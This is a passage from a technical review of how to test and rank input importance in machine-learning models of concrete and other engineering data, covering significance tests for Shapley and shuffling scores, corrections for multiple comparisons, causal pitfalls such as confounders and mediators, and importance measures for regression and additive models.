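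| The input adds nothing once the others are known | $x_j\perp y\mid\mathbf{x}_{\sim j}$ | The input has information that the others lack |
| Input A matters no more than input B | $\varphi_A\le\varphi_B$ | A belongs above B in the ranking |

Tests of the first two hypotheses can give opposite results, as they would for specimen width in the fibre-reinforced concrete data. If the 1,204 rows were independent, even width's weak correlation with strength would give a p-value below one in a billion for the first hypothesis. But if width equals length in every row, no amount of such data could reject the second. For the two coin flips, the first hypothesis is true and the second is false.

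Only the third hypothesis is about a ranking, and it depends on the importance measure $\varphi$. Two engineers using different measures can therefore both correctly reject it in opposite directions.

### Which score bears on which hypothesis?

The guide by Ewald and colleagues works out what a nonzero score implies for each method. For squared error, the main results are:

| Score | What a nonzero value implies | Conditions |
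| --- | --- | --- |
| Training on the input alone | It is related to the output | The model is the best possible |
| Plain shuffling | It is related to the output | The input is independent of the other inputs once the output is known |
| Conditional shuffling | It adds something to the others | The replacement values have the correct conditional distribution |
| Dropping the input and retraining | It adds something to the others | Both models are the best possible |
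| Conditional Shapley values of the error | It adds something to at least one subset of the others | The model is the best possible |

These results apply to the exact scores an engineer would get from unlimited data. A score from a finite table is almost never exactly zero, so a test is needed. Even an exact score of zero does not prove that an input is unrelated to the output, because an input that changes only the scatter of the strength, and not its average, scores zero under squared error.

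A small score is easily mistaken for zero, and Ewald and colleagues seem to make this mistake in their guide. In their simulation, the output is $x_4+x_5+x_4x_5$ plus noise, and $x_4$ is a slightly noisy copy of $x_3$. They write that only $x_5$ adds something to the other inputs. But $x_4$ does too, because it is in the formula and $x_3$ is an imperfect substitute. Removing $x_4$ raises the lowest possible mean squared error from 0.01 to 0.03, while removing $x_5$ raises it by about 2, so the score of $x_4$ is too small to see on a bar chart. A test on their 3,000 held-out rows would detect it easily.

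There is disagreement about which hypothesis plain shuffling can test. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* argues that it can test the second but not the first. Suppose the output is a function of the inputs plus independent noise, and no input is an exact function of the others. The best possible predictor then ignores any input that adds nothing, so shuffling that input changes nothing. This argument is correct for the best possible predictor but need not hold for a fitted model. In the guide's simulation, a linear model with interactions had an $R^2$ of 0.997 on test rows but still contained the term $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are near-copies of each other and unrelated to the output. The two parts nearly cancel in real rows but not in shuffled ones, so both inputs received some importance. I would therefore trust plain shuffling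 for the second hypothesis only when no inputs are near-copies of each other.

The same paper adds that nobody has a fully valid test for plain shuffling. Chamma and colleagues found that an ordinary t-test produces too many false positives when inputs are strongly correlated. When an input adds nothing, its score and the row-to-row spread of that score both shrink towards zero, and the usual normal approximation fails.

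In one better test of the second hypothesis, the analyst trains the network once and computes its error on held-out rows. The analyst then repeatedly replaces the input with random values that fit the other inputs in each row, recomputing the error each time. The p-value is roughly the share of replacements that predict at least as well as the real values. This works for any network, good or bad, as long as the replacement values have the correct conditional distribution, which the analyst has to estimate for concrete mixes.

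Tests that ignore dependence between inputs can produce false positives, where an input with no true effect appears significant. *AICO* (2025) describes a test that sets an input to its mean and measures the effect on the model's performance. When two inputs are related, this can force the model to extrapolate, which makes false positives more common. Random starting weights seem to contribute to the problem, and averaging several networks reduces their influence.

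### Why significance does not give an order

Suppose input A has an importance score of 10 and input B a score of 7, each with a standard error of 2. Both scores differ clearly from zero. But if the errors are independent, the gap of 3 has a standard error of 2.8, so the data provide little evidence about which input matters more. A third input with a score of 4 and a standard error of 0.5 would have the smallest p-value of the three but the lowest score. Sorting inputs by p-value therefore ranks them partly by how precisely their scores are estimated.

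To establish an order, the analyst has to test the gap itself. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, do this for scores that are averages over rows, such as average absolute SHAP values. With $d_i$ as the difference between the values of A and B in row $i$, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s_d$ its standard deviation over rows and $n$ the number of rows. They test every pair and turn the results into a range of places for each input. Its highest possible place is one plus the number of inputs that score significantly above it. Its lowest is the total number of inputs minus the number that score significantly below it.

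The ranges can be wide in small samples. Neuhof and Benjamini fitted boosted trees to bike rental data and ranked the inputs repeatedly, each time using a different sample of 50 rows. One order appeared in 69% of the samples, and another, which placed working day and month differently, appeared in 29%. The model stayed the same, so all of this variation came from the choice of rows.

### Testing many inputs or pairs

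Eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of at least one false positive when every null hypothesis is true. Comparing every pair of inputs takes 28 tests for eight inputs and 136 for 17. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 28 pairs a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.18%. This requires a gap of about 3.1 standard errors instead of 2.

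Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as many hypotheses. With $m$ tests, it compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

However, correcting for all pairs drastically reduces the chance of detecting a real difference, according to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024). In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, ranges that should have been right 90% of the time were right almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. Statisticians are still working on alternatives, such as the sets of possible rankings in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025).

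### A concrete ranking with standard errors

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides the strongest case for a supportable ranking, using 800 rows of the UCI concrete data. The scores divide the variance of a model's predictions among the eight inputs by the Shapley rule, with conditional replacement, and each score has a standard error. Gnasso tests each score against zero, with a Bonferroni correction, but does not test pairs of scores against each other.

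The printed errors are enough for a rough test of the pairs. The last column below applies Holm's method to all 28 of them, treating the errors of different inputs as independent:

| Input | Score (MPa²) | Standard error | Possible places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 107.9 | 5.6 | 1 |
| Cement | 64.7 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Water | 38.4 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Superplasticizer | 20.8 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Fine aggregate | 12.1 | 2.0 | 5–7 |
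| Slag | 10.0 | 1.5 | 5–8 |
| Coarse aggregate | 7.7 | 1.5 | 5–8 |
| Fly ash | 5.3 | 1.3 | 6–8 |

The first three places hold even if the errors are correlated in the least favourable way, but superplasticizer's fourth place does not. Water's score is 14.6 standard errors from zero and cement's is 12.1, although cement's score is much larger.

All eight inputs pass the test against zero, but this doesn't show that the model uses all eight, because conditional Shapley values are also nonzero for unused inputs that are correlated with used ones. In one of Gnasso's simulations, such an input was significant in all 60 repetitions.

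### Are the standard errors right?

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true score in 95% of repeated samples. With independent inputs and 500 rows, Gnasso's intervals contained it in 91% to 96% of samples. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, this fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other.

More data made this worse. Gnasso blames near-collinearity, which makes the conditional distributions hard to estimate. The printed numbers suggest a simpler cause. In this simulation the model is $2x_1+x_2+x_3$, and $x_1$ contributes 8.41 if it joins before $x_2$ but only 0.76 if it joins after. The exact score is the average, 4.585. Gnasso's estimator samples 30 random orders for each of three parts of the data. If all the rows in a part share the same 30 orders, luck in how many of them put $x_1$ first adds an error of

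$$\frac{(8.41-0.76)/2}{\sqrt{90}}\approx0.40$$

however many rows there are. Combining this with the printed standard error predicts the actual spread of the estimates closely:

| Rows | Printed standard error | Predicted spread | Actual spread | Coverage for $x_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 46% |

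If this explanation is right, the problem is easy to fix, because an analyst can go through all 256 subsets of eight inputs. Gnasso varied the number of orders, but only with independent inputs, where the order makes no difference.

The concrete analysis used the same settings, so its standard errors are probably too small as well, but the top of the ranking should still hold. Cement's lead over water would lose significance in the corrected test only if the difference between their contributions varied from order to order with a standard deviation of about 57 MPa², more than twice the lead itself.

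Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. Gnasso draws the replacement values from a Gaussian copula, which concrete mixes don't follow. In a simulation that also violated this assumption, coverage for the two affected inputs fell to 80% and 88%. The error estimates also assume that the rows are independent, which is doubtful for a table compiled from several older collections.

### From boosted trees to networks

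Gnasso's concrete model is a set of boosted decision trees, so none of these numbers come from a neural network. The method accepts any prediction function, and there is some reason to expect a similar result at the top of a network's ranking. Conditional Shapley scores hardly change when a network relies on one near-duplicate input instead of another, and curing age also ranked first in the neural network for alkali-activated slag. But the standard errors apply to one fitted model, so they leave out the variation between seeds, which was large in the networks trained on the tumour data.

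An engineer can include that variation by treating each retrained network as one observation in the paired test. Neuhof and Benjamini did this with random forests trained on resampled data, and the ranking was still visibly uncertain with 10 forests. Resampled training sets share many rows, so the models are not fully independent. Ewald and colleagues describe a correction that widens the intervals to account for this. An observed gap of half a standard deviation needs about 45 networks to pass a test corrected for 28 pairs, whereas a simple average needs 11.

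## Does the ranking hold for the physical system?

Even a precise importance score only describes a model's predictions, but an engineer who changes a mix wants to know how the concrete will change. Naser (2022), in *Simplifying Causality*, separates predictive questions from causal ones and quotes the economist James Heckman's definition of a causal effect as the change in an outcome when someone changes one factor and holds all the others constant. An input can predict an outcome well without having a causal effect on it. For example, a falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure comes before both, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm.

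### Seeing and intervening

*Causality, Causal Discovery, and Causal Inference in Structural Engineering* (Naser, 2022) uses the example of a steel girder and an anti-corrosion coating. In Judea Pearl's notation, $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability of corrosion $y$ among girders that happen to have coating $x$, and $P(y\mid do(x))$ is the probability of corrosion if an engineer sets the coating to $x$. Most machine-learning models estimate $P(y\mid x)$.

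The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose engineers coat most girders near the sea and few inland, and measure the steel lost after ten years:

| Location | Uncoated girders | Average loss (mm) | Coated girders | Average loss (mm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coast | 10 | 1.0 | 90 | 0.5 |
| Inland | 90 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 |
| All | 100 | 0.28 | 100 | 0.46 |

A model that knows only the coating predicts more corrosion for coated girders, although the coating halves the loss in both places. If the location $z$ is the only thing that affects both coating and corrosion, the effect of coating follows from

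$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid do(x)]=\sum_z P(z)\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,z]$$

which gives 0.30 mm with the coating and 0.60 mm without it. An engineer can do this calculation with a network by setting every row to "coated", averaging the predictions, and repeating with "uncoated". The answer is right only if the table includes every common cause and the network predicts well for rare combinations, such as uncoated girders on the coast.

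Naser writes that data alone can't give an accurate answer about an intervention unless they come from an experiment. This is a little too strong. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (Graham, 2022) reviews methods that estimate the effects of engineering interventions from non-experimental data, though these methods also need assumptions about what causes what.

Naser also warns against trusting correlations, using a deliberately silly example. The number of US building failures had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of new civil engineering PhDs from 1991 to 1996, but only 0.36 from 1989 to 2000.

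The steel-polypropylene fibre study treated its SHAP ranking as a fact about concrete. That fits the phrase "the false perception of inference", from the subtitle of Naser's *An engineer's guide to eXplainable Artificial Intelligence and Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). Zaker Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond development* that the variables a model needs for accurate predictions may not be the ones that drive the engineering process.

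### A cause hidden behind its own effect

More water per kilogram of cement makes concrete weaker, because the excess water evaporates and leaves pores. Suppose that, with $r$ as the water-cement ratio and $e$ as variation from other sources such as compaction,

$$\text{porosity (\%)}=2+20r+e \qquad \text{strength (MPa)}=90-4\times\text{porosity}$$

Raising the ratio from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 2 percentage points of porosity and lowers strength by 8 MPa. But a perfect network given both the ratio and the measured porosity predicts strength from the porosity alone, so its slope for the ratio is zero and shuffling the ratio doesn't change its predictions.

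The zero correctly describes how strength would change if the ratio rose and porosity stayed the same, but few engineers would ask about that case. To learn the ratio's full effect, the engineer should leave out porosity and any other measurement that the ratio affects. The network's predictions will then be less accurate, because porosity also reflects compaction. Choosing inputs to minimize prediction error can therefore hide the effect of the one quantity the engineer controls.

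### A false driver

Suppose the cement from plant A contains 1% magnesium oxide (MgO) and reaches 60 MPa on average, while the cement from plant B contains 2% and reaches 52 MPa. The difference in strength comes entirely from how the plants grind their cement, which nobody recorded. A network trained on these data learns to predict 8 MPa less strength for each additional percentage point of MgO.

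The checks from earlier sections would not expose the mistake. The network would rely on MgO with every seed, conditional shuffling would give MgO a high score, and a significance test would give it a very small p-value. But if plant B bought limestone with less magnesium, the predicted strength would rise by 8 MPa while the real strength would stay at 52 MPa. More samples from the same two plants would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Recording how finely each plant grinds would help if some plants combined coarse grinding with low MgO, or fine grinding with high MgO.

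### An input that hardly varied

Curing age ranks first in several analyses of concrete data. If an engineer kept only the specimens tested at 28 days, age would be constant and its importance would be zero, even though concrete still hardens with time.

An input that varies only a little can be almost as hard to detect. Suppose strength rises by 0.5 MPa for each degree of curing temperature and by 0.1 MPa for each kilogram of cement. Laboratories hold the temperature at 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the cement content has one of 100 kg. By the formula for a linear equation, the permutation importance is 0.5 for temperature and 200 for cement. Yet if the same slope holds in colder conditions, curing at 5 °C on a building site lowers strength by 7.5 MPa, as much as leaving out 75 kg of cement. Naser notes that a researcher studying causes may keep a variable with strong causal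 ties even when it is statistically insignificant.

A wide range doesn't help much if the data leave gaps in it. Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues used 3,512 computer simulations of the shear strength of slotted steel channels. A random forest ranked steel thickness and slot length far above the other inputs, but the data contained only nine combinations of the two. In ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the rows and tests it on the rest, the best tree-based models had about a quarter of the linear models' error.

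They then kept all rows with the same thickness and slot length together, so the models had to predict combinations they had not seen. The forest's error rose sharply and the linear models did better, even though some of the withheld combinations lay in the middle of the range. Thickness could therefore deserve its high rank even though the forest predicted the effect of a new thickness badly. Tree-based models are especially prone to this because their predictions change in steps, but Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues saw similar results with other models that had scored well.

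### Ingredients that must add up

Heckman's definition runs into trouble with a concrete mix, because nobody can change one ingredient of a cubic metre and hold all the others constant. Suppose a mix contains only cement, water and aggregate, whose shares of the volume $x_j$ add up to 100%. For any number $k$,

$$a_0+\sum_j a_jx_j=(a_0-100k)+\sum_j(a_j+k)\,x_j$$

An engineer can thus add the same number to every coefficient without changing the prediction for any possible mix. These three formulas are equivalent:

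| Formula | Cement (MPa per 1%) | Water | Aggregate | Order by absolute size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $k=0$ | 3 | −2 | 0.5 | Cement, water, aggregate |
| $k=-3$ | 0 | −5 | −2.5 | Water, aggregate, cement |
| $k=2$ | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | Cement, aggregate, water |

Cement can rank first or last among the three inputs. Conditional shuffling does not resolve this. Any two shares determine the third, so shuffling one share conditional on the other two leaves it unchanged, and all three inputs score zero.

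The formulas do agree about exchanges. Replacing 1% of the volume, or about 31 kg of cement, has these effects in all three:

| What makes room for the cement | Change in strength (MPa) |
| --- | --- |
| Less water | +5.0 |
| Less aggregate | +2.5 |
| Less aggregate, with enough extra water to keep a water-cement ratio of 0.5 | −1.4 |

The effect of adding 20 kg of cement is therefore undefined until the engineer specifies what the cement replaces. In real tables the recorded ingredients add up only approximately, because air content and densities vary. The data then contain a little information about $k$, but often so little that two equally accurate networks can have different values of it.

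### Cement from 23 producers

*Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (Ghorayeb, Rößler and colleagues, July 2026) shows how several of these problems arise in good industrial data. The study analysed 476 cement samples from 23 European producers, which one laboratory had tested over 27 years. Its main analysis covers the 311 samples of ordinary Portland cement (CEM I). Linear and tree-based models predicted strength after 28 days from chemistry and fineness with an average error of about 3 MPa, and the linear models did about as well as the tree-based ones.

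Many of their inputs are collinear. Several describe the same distribution of particle sizes, and others are mineral contents calculated from the oxides. None of their linear models includes both the oxides and the calculated minerals. They report SHAP values for groups of inputs because the values within a collinear group are hard to interpret separately. They computed these values for strength class and water demand, and used correlations and linear coefficients for 28-day strength itself.

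For water demand, the oxides contributed 39% and Blaine fineness, a standard measure of how finely the cement is ground, contributed 38%. Used alone to predict water demand, fineness recovered 65% of the full model's $R^2$ and the oxides only 42%. Ghorayeb and colleagues point out that Blaine fineness dominated the particle-size measurements partly because more samples had a Blaine value; the particle-size measurements were missing for 36% of the CEM I samples. An input can therefore gain importance just because laboratories measured it more often.

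The order of the inputs also changed with the range of cements in the data. Across all the cement types, calcium oxide and density correlated most strongly with strength, because they partly reflect a sample's content of clinker, the burnt material that gives cement its strength. Within CEM I, where the clinker content varies less, measures of fineness had the strongest correlations.

Ghorayeb and colleagues state that their SHAP values describe the fitted model and "are not interpreted as causal effects". They apply this caution to MgO, which has a correlation of about −0.30 with strength. MgO may simply reflect a plant's raw materials and production conditions, and their data can't separate this from an effect of MgO itself. The producer alone explains only 5% of the variance in strength, but adding it to a linear model with oxides and particle sizes raises the $R^2$ from 0.63 to 0.70.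 This suggests that plants differ in ways that affect strength but that the routine measurements miss. A more direct check would be whether the coefficient of MgO changes when the producer is added to the model, which the study doesn't report.

The models also predicted the strength of cement from producers outside their training data, with average errors of 2.9 to 3.2 MPa. This makes it less likely that they had only learned the practices of particular plants. But an association can hold at every plant without being causal if the plants share a practice. For example, producers who want high early strength tend to grind finer and use more alkali, so fineness and alkali content rise together.

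Ghorayeb and colleagues rightly say that their SHAP values don't provide causal knowledge, but they also suggest that their model could help to optimise the composition and fineness of cement. An engineer would need causal knowledge to do that, because it means changing those inputs.

### Good predictions from the wrong inputs

Hydrologists saw more than twenty years ago that a low error does not show whether a network has learned the right relationship. The simulated series on which Kingston and colleagues tried their randomisation test is an example. The table compares the connection weights of their final network with those of the network from the first round, which still had all 15 earlier values as inputs:

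| | True coefficient | Network with 3 inputs | Network with 15 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step earlier | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| 4 steps earlier | −0.6 | −0.68 | −1.34 |
| 9 steps earlier | −0.5 | −0.56 | −0.99 |
| 12 steps earlier | 0 | – | 3.50 |
| 13 steps earlier | 0 | – | 3.53 |
| Prediction error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

Kingston and colleagues plotted the two networks' predictions but could not tell which network was better, because the curves almost coincided. They had to examine the weights to see that the larger network used inputs that have no role in the formula.

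The weights probably make the larger network look more wrong than it was. If raising the value 12 steps earlier by 1 raised the prediction by 3.5, the two networks' predictions could not have been so similar. Hidden units whose output barely changed with their inputs on most rows would explain both the large weights and the similar predictions. The comparison also uses the error on noisy data, where a network can lower its error by fitting the noise. Kingston and colleagues had a noise-free version of the series and report errors of 0.100 and 0.125 on it for their final networks, but give no such error for the network with 15 inputs.

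The researchers could recognise the wrong inputs because they had written the formula themselves. For real rivers, they recommend comparing what a network has learned with what hydrologists know about the physical processes.

### When agreement with engineering knowledge is evidence

Engineers often treat a ranking as confirmed when it matches what they know. Naser's *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* recommends checking explanations against known mechanics before accepting them. It describes a random forest that predicts the fire resistance of concrete columns, with an $R^2$ of 0.75 on test data. For one column, SHAP gave some inputs the opposite sign from LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, and some of the results contradicted physics.

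How much agreement proves depends on how often a wrong ranking would agree as well:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{agrees})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{agrees})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{agrees}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose 90% of correct rankings and 60% of wrong ones match the engineer's expectations. A match then multiplies the odds that the ranking is correct by only 1.5. The 60% may well be realistic for concrete data, because cement and age are strongly related to strength in most tables, so almost any method will rank them near the top.

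Agreement with expectations is even weaker evidence if the engineer discards implausible rankings until a plausible one appears, because this selects the expected answer. With five independent attempts, using different seeds or importance measures, at least one ranking would match expectations 99% of the time even if the rankings were wrong. If they were right, at least one would match almost always, so finding a match would raise the odds that the ranking is right by about 1%.

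Comparing a model's results with engineers' expectations does not test the model if engineers can explain either direction of an effect after seeing it. *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* reports that an off-centre load lowers the fire resistance of one column, and counts this as agreement with mechanics. For another column, it seems to list the same direction of effect among the unrealistic results.

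A ranking that agrees with an engineer's expectation is better evidence when the engineer writes down the expectation first, fixes the method and seeds, and reports every result. It also helps if the expectation covers something simple correlations would not reveal, such as which input should matter most before a beam cracks and which afterwards. The direction of each input's effect is worth checking as well as its rank. The network for the nitrophenol sensor gave the expected ranking, but its printed weights implied that the predicted concentration fell as the pollutant's own signal rose.

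Even when a ranking agrees well with what an engineer expects, the agreement mainly supports the part the engineer already knew. If cement and age come first as expected, that is little evidence that fly ash belongs below coarse aggregate.

### From a ranking to an experiment

Rankings are more useful for finding faults than for confirming a model. With the same percentages as before, 10% of right rankings and 40% of wrong ones disagree, so disagreement divides the odds that a ranking is right by four. A surprising rank gives the engineer a reason to look for a data error, a missing variable or an input that hardly varied. Such a search can find faults like the suspect superplasticizer value in the fibre-reinforced concrete data.

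If the surprising result passes these checks, it becomes a hypothesis. In the cement study, potassium oxide has the strongest negative correlation with strength of any oxide. In the linear models, an increase of one standard deviation (0.3 percentage points) in potassium oxide is associated with a decrease in strength of about 2.2 MPa. Ghorayeb and colleagues call this a signal in the population of cements rather than an isolated causal effect.

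A controlled experiment could test the effect of potassium. The engineer would make batches with two levels of potassium, keep the fineness and the rest of the recipe as similar as possible, and randomise the order of production and testing. If repeated batches vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 MPa, testing eight batches at each level would give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.2 MPa. Randomisation breaks the link between potassium and whatever else the producers do differently, including things nobody measured.

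The engineer must still decide how to change the potassium. Adding a potassium salt to finished cement differs from burning clinker with more potassium in it, which may also change the clinker's minerals. The added potassium must also replace something else in the mix.

An experiment could separate fineness from mineral content in the same way. In an additional set of seven cements, Ghorayeb and colleagues found that the two classed as having ordinary early strength were finer on average than the five classed as having high early strength, but reached 24.8 MPa after a day, compared with 30.5 MPa for the others. The two groups also differed in their minerals, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fineness. Grinding one clinker to two finenesses would isolate it for that clinker. Testing two levels of fineness and two of potassium in all four combinations would also show whether the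 effect of one depends on the other. To learn whether the result holds more widely, the engineer would have to repeat the experiment with clinker from other plants.

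## Do other kinds of model rank inputs better?

Dependent inputs are hard to rank with any model fitted to the same table, not only neural networks. Linear regression is the clearest example because it has one readable coefficient per input, and a computer can find the best-fitting coefficients exactly, without random starting weights.

### Linear regression with dependent inputs

Suppose the output is $1.5x_1+0.5x_2$ plus noise with a variance of 4. Both inputs have a variance of 1, their correlation $\rho$ is 0.99, and the table has 200 rows. With $\sigma^2$ as the noise variance and $n$ as the number of rows, the standard error of each coefficient is about

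$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho^2)}}=\sqrt{\frac{4}{200\times0.0199}}\approx1.0$$

The coefficient of $x_2$ is therefore negative in about 31% of samples, and the two coefficients are in the wrong order just as often. Their sum has a standard error of only 0.14, so the regression estimates the joint effect well. Wallard (2015), in *Using Explained Variance Allocation to analyse Importance of Predictors*, describes the same two problems in market research, where coefficients change between samples and take negative values that make no sense to the analyst.

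More data would correct the coefficients in this example but would not settle the ranking. *Variable importance in regression models* (Grömping, 2015) lists seven simple ways to rank the inputs of a linear regression. The table applies several of them to $y=2x_1-x_2+0.9x_3$, an equation with no noise or estimation error. Each input has a variance of 1, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $x_3$ is independent of both. The variance of $y$ is 2.21.

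| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute coefficient | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Variance explained alone | 1.21 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Variance explained when added last | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Variance added, entering as $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 1.21 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Variance added, entering as $x_2,x_1,x_3$ | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 3, 1, 2 |
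| Coefficient times covariance with $y$ | 2.20 | −0.80 | 0.81 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Variance added, averaged over all orders | 0.985 | 0.415 | 0.81 | 1, 3, 2 |

The input $x_2$ can rank second or last, and $x_3$ can take any of the three places. If the inputs were uncorrelated, every row of variances would be 4, 1 and 0.81. *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) gives the general rule that, with uncorrelated inputs, the explained variance is the sum of the variances that each input explains alone.

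Each of the last four rows adds up to 2.21. Grömping rejects shares that depend on the order in which inputs enter the model, because inputs rarely have a natural order. She also rejects the product of coefficient and covariance, because it can give negative shares. Averaging each input's share over all orders avoids both problems. This is the Shapley rule, which statisticians call LMG when they apply it to linear regression.

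But LMG gives credit to correlated inputs even if their coefficients are zero. PMVD, an alternative, weights the orders so that such inputs get none. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) reports that as the correlation between two inputs approaches 1, their LMG shares become equal, while their PMVD shares depend on the data and have wide confidence intervals. It is therefore hard to get both stable shares and zeros for unused inputs when inputs are strongly correlated.

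LMG can also be impossible to compute exactly, because it uses every subset of the inputs. *Importance measures with dependent inputs* (Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon, 2025) describes a linear regression for neutron flux with about 2,000 correlated inputs, and so about $2^{2000}$ subsets.

Standardised coefficients, which multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input and divide by that of the output, can rank inputs differently in two datasets that follow the same equation. Suppose strength rises by 0.1 MPa per kilogram of cement and falls by 0.3 MPa per kilogram of water. In a laboratory where cement has a standard deviation of 100 kg and water 20 kg, cement ranks first (10 against 6, before the division). In another, where cement has a standard deviation of 40 kg and water still 20 kg, water ranks first (6 against 4). Grömping concludes that no importance measure for regression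 has a convincing theoretical basis, but considers some of them useful for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of the subject.

### Which difficulties belong to networks?

The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The inputs it keeps are not necessarily the important ones. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, coefficients of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 give the same predictions and the same penalty. If they are nearly identical, the lasso often keeps one and drops the other, and a new sample can reverse the choice.

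Ensembles of decision trees are no easier to interpret than networks. *Enhancing Variable Importance in Random Forests* (2024) notes that people usually regard them as black boxes too. Their most common built-in importance measure adds up how much each split on an input reduces the error, and this total can differ between trees that make identical predictions. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the output is 1 only if both are 1. If a tree splits on $x_1$ first, that split reduces the variance by 0.0625, and the later split on $x_2$ reduces it by 0.125. Splitting on $x_2$ first swaps the two inputs' importances. An ensemble averages over many trees, which evens out some of this difference.

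Three difficulties are more particular to networks:

- **Symmetries of the hidden units.** Reordering hidden units, reversing their signs or rescaling them changes the weights but not the predictions. A linear regression has only one best set of coefficients, unless one input is an exact linear combination of the others.
- **Starting weights.** An exact solver for linear regression doesn't need a random starting point. Forests and boosted trees do depend on the seed when they sample rows or inputs at random, but on the tumour data that Caraker and colleagues used, the networks' rankings were unstable for far more pairs of inputs than those of boosted trees.
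- **Erratic extrapolation.** A linear equation continues in a straight line outside the data, and a tree ensemble stays flat. A network can rise, fall or level off, and two equally accurate networks can do different things.

Predictable extrapolation isn't necessarily correct. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, random forests misranked the correlated inputs just as networks did, and the linear equations succeeded because the true function was linear. Trees have no starting weights, but an engineer who replaced a network with them would still have to deal with dependent inputs.

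### Additive models

An additive model gives each input its own curve:

$$\hat{y}=a_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$$

A neural additive model sums one curve per input, and each curve is a small network. The engineer can plot every curve and see, for example, where more water starts to lower the predicted strength. If the inputs are independent, the first-order index, the total-effect index and the Shapley effect of an input all equal its curve's share of the variance of the prediction, so the three measures give the same ranking.

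Dependence between inputs makes this ranking unreliable too. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal, adding any smooth curve to $f_1$ and subtracting it from $f_2$ hardly changes the predictions. Additive models also can't represent interactions. For the earlier function $x_1+2x_2x_3$, the best additive fit is $x_1$, which explains 20% of the variance and gives $x_2$ and $x_3$ no importance.

Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, study a network that relaxes this restriction. It first forms $M$ weighted sums of the inputs, called projections, and then gives each projection its own curve:

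$$\hat{y}=a_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}g_i\left(\sum_{j=1}^{p}T_{ij}x_j\right)$$

An ordinary network with one hidden layer has the same form, except that all its hidden units share one fixed type of curve. Phan and colleagues prove that with enough projections, the model can approximate any continuous function over a bounded region. The built-in importance of input $j$ is the average size of its weights in the projections:

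$$R_j=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|T_{ij}|$$

This brings back the problem with reading importance from weights. Phan and colleagues show that the weights aren't unique, using the identity

$$x_1x_2=\left(x_1+\tfrac14x_2\right)^2-\left(x_1-\tfrac14x_2\right)^2$$

Here $R_1$ is 1 and $R_2$ is 0.25. Swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the right-hand side gives the same product but also swaps the values of $R_1$ and $R_2$. Phan and colleagues therefore add training penalties that keep the curves similar in size and discourage unnecessary weights. They describe the resulting ranking as an empirical property of the penalised models rather than a guarantee.

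### A test on mathematical knots

The main test of this ranking comes from knot theory, not engineering. The model predicts a knot's signature, a whole number with 14 possible values, from 17 mathematical properties, using data on 243,746 knots. Phan and colleagues trained ten models with eight projections each. The built-in ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with permutation importance and 0.98 with a ranking by average absolute slopes. The same two properties came first and second in all ten models. Setting the top input's weights to zero lowered accuracy from 93.6% to 30.9%, while doing the same to the bottom three inputs had no measurable effect.

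The weights correlate highly with permutation importance and with the slopes, so they summarise how these models use their inputs. But all three measures describe the same trained models, so their agreement doesn't show that the models use the right inputs.

Third place was less stable. It went to the imaginary part of a quantity called the meridional translation in seven models and to the cusp volume in one. The cusp volume is exactly that imaginary part multiplied by the longitudinal translation, which ranked second in every model. Third place varied because, once a model has the longitudinal translation, either of the other two determines the other, just as water content and the water-binder ratio do in concrete data when the binder content is known.

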